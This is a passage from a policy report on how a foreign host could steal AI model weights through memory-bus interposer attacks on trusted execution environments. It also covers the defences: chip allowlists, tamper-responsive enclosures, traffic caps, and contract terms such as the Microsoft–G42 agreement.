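Maintaining such a tree takes time and memory. Processors fetch memory in 64-byte units, and there are about 8 million of these in 512 megabytes and about 17 billion in a terabyte. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) says that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The old limit would have been too small for a large model, but the server version also gave up protection against replay. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) says that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned the stronger cryptography.

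### Reading addresses in 2020

The earliest of these attacks worked even against the stronger encryption. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues put an interposer on a DDR4 memory module (the generation before DDR5) in a computer with the older SGX. They ignored the encrypted data and recorded the addresses, which the processor sends to memory unencrypted.

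In tests on a spelling checker and on Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, the attack recovered most of each program's sensitive data from a single run. A spelling checker finds each word at its own place in a dictionary, so the memory addresses it accesses can reveal the text.

This attack only reads information, and it threatens users more than the model owner. A server copies a file of weights in much the same way whatever numbers the file contains, so the memory addresses reveal little about the weights. The lookups that turn a user's question into tokens are more exposed, as TDXRay later showed through the processor's cache.

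The $170,000 figure was the purchase price of one signal analyser. Lee and colleagues also found two analysers for rent, at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so a small company could already have afforded to rent one for a month. Later comparisons that quote only the purchase price therefore exaggerate how far the cost has fallen.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

BadRAM, published in late 2024 by researchers from KU Leuven in Belgium and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham, is an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that alters memory instead of just observing it. A small chip on each memory module stores the module's size, which the processor reads at startup. The researchers changed the stored size to make the module appear larger than it was. Some of the extra addresses then pointed to the same memory locations as protected addresses, and the hypervisor could use them to bypass AMD's access rules.

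The hypervisor could still read only ciphertext, but it could corrupt that ciphertext or replay old copies. According to *When Memory Lies*, a summary of the team's work, this was enough to fully compromise SEV-SNP's attestation. De Meulemeester and Wilke put the total cost at about $10.

An attacker needs to handle the module only once, so a supplier or repair contractor could alter it before it goes into the server. An inspector would find no extra device on the circuit board.

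AMD responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses at startup, which Intel's server processors already had. In 2025 researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham built Battering RAM, an interposer that creates duplicate addresses after startup, when the processors no longer check for them. KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros.

The attack works on servers with DDR4 memory and Intel or AMD processors. Intel acknowledges that the attack lets an attacker freely read and write memory protected by SGX and can expose SGX's attestation keys. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot fix the problem.

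If an attacker could do the same to a confidential virtual machine on an AI server, they could read the weights in main memory without first obtaining the data key. Nobody has reported trying this with a model. The demonstration is also less relevant to recent servers, which use DDR5. Intel says that a memory-integrity mode on its newer processors can help stop attacks based on duplicate addresses. AMD's SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 use Milan processors, which a model owner should already reject because an administrator can extract the processors' root secret.

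### WireTap

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced WireTap on 30 September 2025. They attached a read-only interposer to DDR4 servers with Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, built a dictionary of ciphertexts and used it to extract an SGX attestation key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the equipment cost under $1,000 and the attack took less than 45 minutes.

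The most useful result for a model owner came from Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions encrypted. A computer must pass attestation to join the network, and it then receives the master secret from which the network derives its keys. The researchers joined a test version of the network with a forged attestation and received the master secret. An AI company's key server also relies on attestation when it releases the key to a model.

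### TEE.fail

On 28 October 2025 the WireTap group announced TEE.fail, an attack that works on the DDR5 memory used in newer servers. WireTap and Battering RAM had worked only on DDR4, which left open the possibility that DDR5's faster signals would defeat a cheap interposer. The TEE.fail equipment again cost less than $1,000, and one version fitted in a briefcase.

Chuang and colleagues tested servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 design, which includes the Turin generation. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the fourth-generation Xeon and the newer Xeon 6. As with WireTap, the interposer only reads data. It observes just one of the server's memory channels, so the attacker must also control the operating system to steer the right data through that channel.

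On the Intel server, the researchers extracted the key that all SGX and TDX attestation on that machine depends on. A protected program uses this key to sign statements. As it signs, it fetches entries from a table, selecting them according to a few bits of the key at a time. Each entry always encrypts to the same distinct ciphertext, so the researchers could see which entries the program fetched and work out the key from a single signature. Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully up to date at the time.

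Anyone with the key can sign a statement claiming that any software is running under Intel's protection. One forged TDX statement contained nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification procedure still gave it the highest trust rating. The forger's computer needs neither protection nor an Intel chip.

The result on AMD was narrower. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine even with ciphertext hiding turned on, which does not work against a device on the wiring. They did not extract AMD's attestation key. Intel's attestation key passes through main memory, whereas on AMD servers a separate security processor does the signing. An attacker using this method on AMD therefore has to put the interposer on the machine that handles the secret. With Intel, any server of a suitable model may work, including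 one the attacker bought second-hand.

Nvidia's attestation report proves that a genuine GPU has protection turned on, but not which virtual machine is using that GPU. The researchers could therefore pass the check on the AI chip with a genuine report from another computer. They combined this report with a forged Intel attestation and ran two programs, one of them an interface to a language model, without any protection while both checks passed.

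TEE.fail did not attack Nvidia's chip itself. The researchers extracted no key from it, read nothing from its high-bandwidth memory and did not get through its firewall. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that the attack defeats Nvidia's confidential computing. This fairly describes what a remote customer can trust, but could mislead a reader into thinking that the chip itself was compromised.

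The researchers also tested TEE.fail on a copy of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars a month. They found that a dishonest operator could obtain the system's secret settings and profit from customers' transactions undetected. In October 2025 The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

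| Attack | Target | Reads or alters memory | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-bus attack, 2020 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Reads addresses | Most of two programs' sensitive data | $170,000 to buy, or from $6,500 a month |
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 and DDR5 modules | Alters | Broken attestation | About $10 |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Both | Access to protected memory | Under €50 |
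| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, DDR4 | Reads | Attestation key, a test network's master secret | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Reads | Intel attestation key, signing keys on AMD | Under $1,000 |

### Who could carry out such an attack

The parts for TEE.fail fit within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to amateurs, its weakest class of attacker. Developing the attack also took the skill of six specialists. But they have published their design, as the Battering RAM team did, so the next attacker can skip much of that work. Chuang and colleagues think a computer hobbyist could carry out the attack.

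Goodin says the attack takes three minutes and the Ritual engineer says 15, either of which fits within an ordinary repair visit. A bribed contractor would not control the operating system and would need an accomplice among the administrators. The operator already has both physical and administrative access, and can work on its own server for as long as it likes.

An attacker can remove the interposer after capturing an attestation key and still use the key, so a later inspection may find nothing.

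### How a forged attestation could release a model's key

An operator with a stolen Intel attestation key could forge a statement, as it could with a Milan root secret, and get the model owner's key server to send the data key to an unprotected computer. If the key server also required a GPU report, the operator could borrow one. With the data key, the operator could decrypt the weights already on its disks.

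No published experiment has used a forged attestation to obtain proprietary weights. Researchers have demonstrated most of the steps separately, so the claim that weights could be stolen this way is an inference.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server | Demonstrated by TEE.fail |
| Pass Intel's verification with a forged statement | Demonstrated by WireTap and TEE.fail |
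| Pass the GPU check with a report from another computer | Demonstrated by TEE.fail |
| Receive a valuable secret in return for a forged attestation | Demonstrated by WireTap on a test network |
| Receive the key to a proprietary model | Inferred |
| Decrypt the model's weights with that key | Inferred, but ordinary decryption once the thief has the key |

The first inferred step depends on how the AI company has set up its key server. A server that accepts any genuine, updated Intel processor would probably release the key, but one that accepts only particular processors, or also checks a machine's location, might refuse. Meta told Goodin that its WhatsApp service has extra protections that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's protected area. It is unknown which checks, if any, the leading AI companies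 apply to servers abroad.

Guards at the data centre are not enough to prevent this, because a thief could extract the attestation key from a different server in a private workshop and use it to request the decryption key for a model that officially runs in a well-guarded building. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted file and a connection to the key server. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both WireTap and TEE.fail, told Goodin that he cannot tell whether a server is "in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement".

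A model owner can recover more easily from the theft of an Intel key than from the theft of an AMD root secret, but only if someone discovers it. Intel certifies a separate key for each machine, so it can revoke one certificate without affecting other servers once it knows which machine the key came from. However, a request forged with the stolen key may look like an ordinary restart of the model owner's server.

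An attacker might also capture secrets directly from the machine meant to run the model. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a protected program in Secret Network's software and used it to obtain the network's master secret, without forging any attestation. A confidential virtual machine uses a temporary private key for a similar purpose when it receives a model's data key, so capturing that temporary key might expose the weights. This second route is also untested, and it would be harder than forgery in one respect, because the temporary key may be in use for only a moment.

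### The makers' reply and the researchers' answer

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. They say that attacks with a physical interposer are outside their threat models, which define the attackers their products are meant to resist.

Intel points to a 2021 document in which it said its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by someone with physical access. It has not issued a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors. Intel spokesman Jerry Bryant told Goodin that full protection would significantly increase the cost of owning a server.

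AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). The company told Goodin that SEV-SNP can help against someone who reads memory modules after removing power, but does not cover a device attached to the wiring of a running server. It added that modern data centres have other layers of security. Nvidia said that physical controls reduce the risk to its GPUs when combined with protections such as TDX.

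Chuang and colleagues answer that many applications use trusted execution environments explicitly to avoid having to trust the operator. Someone who sets up a server to steal from its users will not protect them from an interposer. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that the makers exclude physical access when "it's the entire point".

The makers' technical documents are consistent about the limits of protection against physical attacks, but marketing has been less careful. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", although its own reference design excludes physical attacks. He also quotes an Anthropic post about protecting chat sessions, which says that the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". That may be true of some attacks, such as the theft of a memory module from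 a switched-off server, but a reader could easily take it to cover an interposer too.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says trusted execution environments are meant to separate whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it. These attacks break that separation because the operator can reach the wiring.

There is still a more modest case for confidential computing. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the technology at Google until 2025. She thinks it is a bad idea to use it to avoid having to trust the host. In her view, its purpose is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive, because a single whistleblower could ruin a large cloud business. This argument fits an American cloud company with customers worldwide. It is weaker for a local operator whose main shareholder is government-owned, since the host state could silence the whistleblower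 and support the business.

### Attacks inside the AI chip's package

All these attacks target a processor's main memory. No published experiment appears to have read weights from the HBM of a running AI chip, decrypted the traffic on the links between GPUs, or extracted the identity key that Nvidia burns into each GPU. Research published in 2026 has produced new defences, as well as software and firmware attacks on processors, such as the extraction of Milan's root secret. Sakurai wrote in September that waiting for robust hardware fixes to the memory attacks was not realistic this year.

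HBM is likely to be harder to attack because it has no slot for an interposer and its wiring runs inside the sealed package. De Meulemeester and Wilke, who broke the protection of removable modules, name two principled defences, closely integrated memory and stronger cryptography. They add that integrating memory closely limits its capacity and makes a system less flexible.

But the weights in HBM are probably unencrypted, so an attacker who succeeded once could obtain the model without needing a dictionary, a forged attestation or a key server.

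The lack of published attacks is only moderate evidence that HBM is safe. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a university group can afford to destroy very few. A state laboratory could use up a hundred chips while practising an attack, and it has no reason to publish.

Such a laboratory might also try to extract a GPU's identity key by interfering with the chip's power supply, as researchers did with Milan processors. Nobody has reported doing this to Nvidia's GPUs, and Shen and Qin note that such attacks are generally harder than attacks on memory. With the key, the laboratory could sign false GPU reports instead of borrowing genuine ones. The key would matter most if Nvidia changed its reports to name the virtual machine using the GPU, which should stop attackers from borrowing genuine reports.

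A state with its own electronics industry could also disguise an interposer as an ordinary memory module. The academic devices are visible to anyone who opens the case and knows what to look for. A disguised version could arrive with a delivery of spare parts and stay in the server for years. There is no public evidence that such a module exists, but the American NSA has planted hardware in network equipment that it intercepted during delivery.

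An attacker does not need any of this extra capability while the cheaper route through main memory remains open. A host state would have more reason to invest in it once model owners had closed that route. The test results apply most directly to servers that combine Nvidia's GPUs with Intel or AMD processors. The GB300 systems planned for Stargate UAE use Nvidia's own Grace processor, which none of these groups tested.

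The Ritual engineer also raises a possibility he calls speculative: Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and a government could order them to hand over the keys for a particular machine. Sakurai also writes that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. The United States government is best placed to issue such an order because both companies are based there. A foreign host state would have to steal the keys from the makers, and could then forge attestations without opening a server.

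## Proposed defences against a host with physical access

No update can fix the memory encryption in processors already on sale, so the quickest defences add stricter checks to the model owner's key server. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can forge a valid attestation with a key extracted from any suitable Intel server, even one in a private workshop. The key server could reject such a forgery if it also checked which machine sent the request.

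### Lists of approved processors

Every server processor has a unique chip ID, which appears in its attestation report or in the certificate the manufacturer issues for its signing key. The model owner can record the chip IDs of the servers it plans to use and configure its key server to reject all others. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists.

A list of chip IDs works even against a forged report. A thief who extracts the key from a second-hand Intel server can sign any statement with it, but Intel's certificate for that key contains the server's chip ID, which the thief can't change without Intel's own signing key.

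A model owner with a few hundred servers can keep the list of chip IDs itself. If it has more servers, or uses machines it does not own, it may prefer to let another organisation vouch for them. In TEE Anchor, the organisation that manages the machines signs a certificate for each chip ID, and the key server checks both this certificate and the chip maker's. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, built a prototype that added about five milliseconds to each check. The organisation can withdraw a certificate at once if it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker to act.

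AMD and Intel have their own ways to link a machine to its owner. AMD gives registered cloud companies a signing key, so a report signed with it shows which company the machine belongs to. Intel lets the owner of a machine sign an endorsement of it. Each method works only on its maker's chips, while TEE Anchor covers both makers' chips and Arm's design. Sakurai could test the Arm design only in emulation because no Arm server with the feature was on sale.

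### Proof of Cloud

A more elaborate scheme uses a second security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which many servers have. It records fingerprints of the software that the machine starts and signs them with a built-in key. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose that the cloud company certify the TPMs in its data centres. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor and the TPM each record its software and sign the record. A remote party checks both signatures and compares the records, which should match only if they come from the same machine. This is meant to stop an attacker from combining a processor record from a machine in a workshop with a TPM record from a respectable data centre.

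The team built the scheme on Google Cloud servers with Intel's TDX and proved, within a formal model, that it stays secure when the attacker controls the host's software. The scheme does not yet work on AMD's SEV-SNP, which records a virtual machine's software only at launch. Sakurai objects that a TPM adds its own weaknesses and is slow, taking 300 to 550 milliseconds to sign a report. The delay hardly matters to a model owner, whose server needs the key only at startup.

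The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chip IDs and machine locations. Members may visit a site to see a machine in person, and a majority must vote to add it to the register. This gives better evidence of location than a certificate from the machine's operator, but it takes much more work.

### When the operator is the attacker

All these schemes rely on trusting whoever guards the machine. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that it would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own servers. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. Both assumptions are reasonable for a large cloud company with customers worldwide, but they rule out the main threat from a foreign host.

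| Arrangement | Who vouches for the machines | Attack stopped | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner's own building | Model owner or its cloud partner | Forgery with a key from an outside server | Bribed technician, host state |
| Space or servers leased from a host operator | Model owner if it bought the servers, otherwise the operator | Forgery by an outsider | Interposer fitted by the operator to an approved server |
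| Customer's machines | Customer | Forgery by an outsider | Interposer fitted by the customer |

In the model owner's own building, a list of approved chips blocks the easiest route for an outside thief, and the owner controls most of the people who could open a server. In a leased building, the owner can use the same list to check that a request comes from an approved processor, but not whether someone has fitted an interposer beside it. If a dishonest operator extracts the signing key from an approved Intel server, the operator's forgeries will contain an approved chip ID. On a customer's premises, the customer's endorsement of its own machines gives the model owner no protection against the customer.

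Some of these "proof of location" checks also prove less than their name implies. A server moved to a laboratory keeps its chip ID and TPM, so it would still pass until its owner noticed and withdrew the certificate. Someone could also have extracted a processor's key before delivery. When a machine goes into service, Sakurai suggests resetting the stored data that could help a forger. This is possible on Intel's chips but would not help on an AMD Milan processor, whose root secret is in permanent fuses.

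A list of named servers still gives some protection against a hostile operator. The operator has to attack a machine that the model owner watches, and if that machine shuts down without explanation, the owner has a reason to stop sending it keys.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes linking the attestation of components to tamper-evident cameras and logged door controls, so that outsiders can check the site as well as the chips. This would make it harder for an operator to edit the footage after a visit. However, a state that controls the building could still cut power to all the equipment at once and attribute the outage to a grid failure.

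### Memory encryption that changes with every write

A lasting fix for main memory would bring back the varying ciphertext and tree of version numbers from Intel's first SGX, with a check value for each block to reveal tampering. This would defeat WireTap and TEE.fail, and should defeat Battering RAM. It would not hide which memory addresses the processor reads, so some information about users' questions would still leak.

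This protection is harder to provide for large memories. If each 64-byte unit of memory needs an 8-byte version number and an 8-byte check value, a terabyte of protected memory needs another 250 gigabytes to hold them. If each entry in the tree covers eight entries below it, 512 megabytes need a tree of eight levels and a terabyte needs one of twelve. In the worst case, the processor must check every level each time it fetches a unit. Keeping the most-used entries inside the chip avoids most of that work, but a model that reads through a terabyte of weights benefits less than a program that repeatedly uses the same few pages.

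A less demanding compromise would give the strong protection only to a small region of memory that holds keys. This would be enough against interposers that only read, since they can recover keys but not whole blocks of weights. The weights would remain exposed to devices that alter memory, and no maker is known to be planning this approach.

Current processors cannot adopt any of these changes because their encryption engine is a fixed circuit. Intel's memory-integrity mode should not stop TEE.fail, because the attack does not alter data. Sakurai says Intel has discontinued the personal-computer version of SGX that had the stronger encryption, partly because it was slow. Chuang and colleagues call for research into strong encryption that can protect the large memories of servers, and they expect interposer attacks to remain workable for the foreseeable future.

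Little is public about future chips, and it is unknown whether Intel, AMD or Nvidia will restore replay protection in a server processor. VentureBeat describes encryption throughout Nvidia's Rubin racks, but that encryption could still be deterministic.

### Keeping readable weights out of the processor's memory

Another remedy is to keep the weights encrypted until they reach the AI chip, so that the processor never decrypts them. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose AI chips that receive data encrypted at its origin, decrypt it only inside the chip and encrypt it again before it leaves. The key server would check the AI chip directly and encrypt the data key so that only that chip could read it. An interposer on main memory would then capture only the well-encrypted file. To read the weights, an attacker would have to reach the HBM inside the chip's package.

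Nvidia's Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE for its protection. Thiergart and colleagues cite a 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, that does not rely on the processor, which is evidence that such protection is feasible. They warn that chip makers need years to develop such features and that buyers have to ask for them before the chip's design is settled. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that, from when a maker starts work on new security hardware inside AI chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years for chips with that hardware to displace older ones in frontier development.

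Software can try to hide the weights sooner. In one family of schemes, the TEE disguises each layer's weights before giving them to an untrusted GPU, then removes the effect of the disguise from the GPU's output. A very simple disguise would shuffle the rows of a table of weights. The GPU would return its results in shuffled order, and the TEE would put them back in order. This is fast, but a thief who worked out the order would have the original weights. Real schemes use better disguises but still trade some secrecy for speed, because undoing the disguise has to take far less computation than doing the whole calculation inside the TEE. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports breaking one of them, ArrowCloak, by using a mathematical regularity that the disguise left intact.

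*CloakLM* applies a related idea to HBM. Ordinary software stores weights in long continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory is easy to reassemble. CloakLM breaks the weights into fragments and scatters them. Running the model still requires locating every fragment, so an attacker who obtains the map, or records the order of reads for long enough, may be able to undo the scattering. CloakLM makes a stolen memory image harder to use, but it would be a poor substitute for encryption against a state laboratory.

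### Enclosures that erase their keys

Banks and certificate authorities have long kept their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, small sealed computers that erase the keys when someone tries to open them. The US government standard FIPS 140 grades the physical protection of such devices, and Level 4 is the highest grade. Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Neither company publishes much about how its protection works, so outsiders cannot easily assess the four devices' good record.

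Petrie and Aarne want similar enclosures around AI chips, mainly so that developers could prove to regulators or rival states how they use the chips. An enclosure around the whole server would also help a model owner, because a technician would have to open it to reach the memory slots.

A typical design wraps the computer in a fine mesh of conducting wire and continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties. A drill that cuts or bends the mesh changes the readings. Other sensors watch for lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden changes in temperature, and a battery keeps them all running when the mains supply is off. When a sensor trips, the device erases its keys. An AI server would also have to wipe its working memory, which holds the decrypted weights. The temperature sensors help protect these weights because they can reveal an attempt to freeze the memory.

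A circuit can also generate the key from the mesh's electrical properties, which differ from one enclosure to the next. Damaging the mesh changes these properties and destroys the key, even if the battery is flat. But generating the key may take seconds, and an attack may take less, so Petrie and Aarne would combine the method with sensors that react within milliseconds.

Some enclosures only leave visible evidence that someone has opened them. This suits an inspector checking afterwards whether a state cheated on a treaty, but it is much less useful to a model owner, who would learn of the theft only after the weights had been stolen.

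### A sealed rack with liquid cooling

Existing modules protect a small computer that performs a few cryptographic operations. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the 72 chips in a large rack would produce up to about 86 kilowatts, all of which has to leave the enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to let heat out of a sealed server enclosure. With air cooling, the air could pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, pipes could run through the enclosure wall behind a similar barrier. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe crosses the wall. None of these is a product, and nobody appears to have published a test of one on a full rack.

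Repairs may be a harder problem. A sealed rack is secure only if nobody opens it, and large racks break often. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year (an invented figure), the chance that all 72 would survive the year is 0.95⁷², or 2.5 per cent. The remedy is to build in spares. With 80 chips at the same failure rate, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least 72 still work after a year. The eight spares add 11 per cent to the number of chips, and they do not protect against failures in pumps, power supplies or cables. Spares work better in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where all the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

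The owner could make the enclosure smaller, so that each repair means discarding one server instead of a rack. An attacker would also gain less from opening a smaller enclosure. But smaller enclosures take longer to design because they must fit each model of server more closely, and the data on the cables between them must be encrypted.

A host state can buy servers of the same kind, open them in a laboratory and learn from each failure before it touches the one that holds the model. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they find the cost hard to estimate. Even so, an enclosure makes an attack riskier for the state. Each sealed server can send the model owner a regular signal that all is well, and a botched attack stops the signal and destroys the key. The owner can then refuse to send keys to that site until its own staff have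 inspected the machine. This works only if the owner treats every unexplained loss of signal as an attack, even when the cause is really a power cut.

An attacker can also leave the enclosure shut and measure the signals that leak through the power and network cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from MIRI, an American AI safety institute, proposes additions to existing equipment to reduce these leaks at sites that outsiders do not trust.

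There is demand for a stronger product. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research what AI security needs most. A tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth. The paper lists the module as something engineers have yet to design and build, so a model owner cannot order one for a site that opens next year.

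### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's August 2026 design covers the whole building. Its secure inference data centres would run only finished models, so they could leave out much of the software and equipment that attackers exploit.

The design divides the system into partitions, so that an intruder in the partition that receives questions does not automatically reach the one that holds the weights. Some of the partitions are connected by data diodes, which are links that can carry data in only one direction. For example, one end may have only a light source and the other only a light sensor, so no software error can make data flow backwards. A site that answers questions must also send the answers out, and for that path the designers rely on strict rules about what may cross. They would use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit or program meets its specification,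 to check the most important components and the protocols between partitions.

RAND considers existing technology sufficient, but this judgement applies to the components, not a complete system, since RAND also recommends that interested organisations start on detailed designs and prototypes. It acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The restrictions would be expensive for an AI company that updates its software every week and sells to thousands of businesses.

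Some parts of this design depend more than others on a friendly site. A proof about a circuit is valid in any country, provided that the installed circuit is the one in the proof and nobody has altered it. A data diode stops a hacker at any site, but a technician with access to both ends can bypass it with a second cable. Restricted physical access depends entirely on who commands the guards. In a building that the host state has a right to enter, a design like RAND's would still protect very well against remote attackers and other tenants, but it would need something like the sealed enclosures to protect against the host.

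The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the same dependence. It calls for buildings that follow American rules for rooms holding intelligence secrets, shielded racks, entrances that admit one person at a time, and thoroughly vetted staff who work in pairs. The draft covers developing models and using them inside the company, on a network with no outside connection. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether serving a model could continue at SL5. RAND says it can, at a specialised site. Neither work shows that a model can be served at SL5 at a site where the police answer to a possible attacker.

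### Putting less at stake

A model owner can also limit what the host would gain if it got in. The ways of doing this have different drawbacks.

| Measure | Speed | Sovereignty of the host country | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on outbound traffic | Little effect on text, slower images and video | Unaffected | Small cost |
| Model owner's own staff and guards | Slower repairs | Less local control and fewer local jobs | Higher wages and travel costs |
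| Weaker models abroad | Unaffected, or faster | Data stay in the country, with a second-best model | Lower prices, some lost customers |
| Serving from home | At least 130 milliseconds more per exchange from California to Abu Dhabi | Data leave the country | Loss of customers who require local processing |

#### Limits on outbound traffic

A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so a site that sells text can run on a narrow outgoing link. A site that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends 400 kilobytes a second. If the link could carry no more than that, a thief using all of it would need 29 days to send a terabyte of weights, and every customer would notice that the answers had stopped. If the thief needed only a tenth of the weights, as RAND advises defenders to assume, the transfer would take about three days.

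The owner has to set the cap high enough for peaks in real traffic. If the cap is twice the average, a thief can use the idle half and finish in the same 29 days, or three, without delaying most answers. The cap therefore gives monitoring more time to catch the theft, but does little without monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit at the boundary of the area where the weights are kept, so that it still works if other measures fail. They would send anything too large for the limit on encrypted drives. A foreign site that only answers questions has no reason to send large files, because the originals are at home, so its owner could forbid outgoing drives.

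The cap has to cover every outbound connection, including the separate network for managing the servers, which engineers may forget because it carries no customer traffic. A cap is strong protection against a remote hacker but only hinders a dishonest administrator. It is weak against the operator, who can add a cable or carry out a drive.

#### The owner's own staff and guards

If the model owner employs everyone who can open a server, a thief has to recruit one of those employees or break in. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or about four people working 40 hours each. If staff must work in pairs, as Thiergart and colleagues require, it takes more than eight people, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The expense is minor at a site with a billion dollars' worth of chips but heavy for a few racks in a shared hall.

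Foreign guards have no authority over the host's police, and local law may forbid them to resist a search. They can still see who comes in, tell the owner and shut down the servers before anyone attaches a device. Their greatest value against a state is probably that they make it hard to disguise a physical attack as an electrical repair. Their families and visas may depend on the same state, so it would be wise to rotate the guards.

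#### Weaker models abroad

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, examines which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions, and on what conditions. One answer is to keep the newest model at home and run an older or smaller one abroad. A thief would then gain less, and very little if models that anyone can download are about as good.

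Customers may refuse to pay full price for last year's model, and a government that has spent billions on a data centre may feel insulted to be offered one. The gap between the older model and the newest also has to be wide enough to matter. A model that can help an attacker break into computer networks is still dangerous after a better one appears, so the owner would have to consider the older model's capabilities as well as its age.

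#### Serving foreign users from home

The surest way to withhold the weights from a foreign host is to keep the model in the owner's country and send only encrypted questions and answers across the border.

Distance adds less delay than one might expect. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Abu Dhabi is about 13,000 kilometres from California, so a question and its answer spend at least 130 milliseconds in transit, and more in practice because real cables take longer routes. A person waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice. The delay would matter more in a spoken conversation, or for an AI agent that consults the model repeatedly, since a hundred exchanges in sequence would add at least 13 seconds.

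The greater loss is of sovereignty. The customer's data come under the power of the model owner's government, which local processing is meant to prevent. Customers also depend on undersea cables and on the continued goodwill of a foreign state. Some would buy from a competitor or run a free model on their own machines instead, and the AI company would lose the revenue.

A company could instead divide the work by sensitivity. A ministry might use an older model on servers in its own country for confidential files, and send less sensitive questions to the newest model abroad. Somebody would then have to decide which questions are sensitive, and the ministry would do without the best model for the work it considers most important.

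## What export rules, licences and contracts require of foreign hosts

A model owner that places weights abroad can bind the host by contract, and the US government can set conditions on the American chips the host wants to buy. Most of the published terms cover who may use the chips, and very few cover who may physically access or administer a server that holds weights. The US government never enforced the most far-reaching rule.

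### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. A month later Smith told Reuters that a second phase of the deal could involve exporting model weights as well as advanced chips (*Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, Free Malaysia Today). Nobody could then encrypt weights while a chip was using them, and Smith thought the promising methods were at least a year away. Chip makers now sell such protection, though it does not cover a device attached to the memory wiring.

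As an alternative, Microsoft considered a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre for the AI chips and weights, with restricted physical access. This resembles the separate room in RAND's SL4 measures. It would keep out other tenants, cleaners and most of the operator's staff. Its effectiveness against G42 itself would depend on who holds the keys to the inner room and who repairs the servers there. The companies had not published their safeguards.

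Microsoft said it could fine G42 for breaking their contract and enforce the fine through arbitration in London, without going through the UAE's courts. If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft could seize G42's assets in many countries. G42 also agreed to check who was using Microsoft's technology and to stop Chinese firms from training models on it.

A fine is a deterrent to a company with assets abroad, but Microsoft would first have to prove that G42 broke the contract, perhaps with records that the operator controls. G42 would also have to pay the fine even if the state ordered the breach. When Reuters reported on the deal, the US and the UAE had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology. Each company gave security assurances to its own government.

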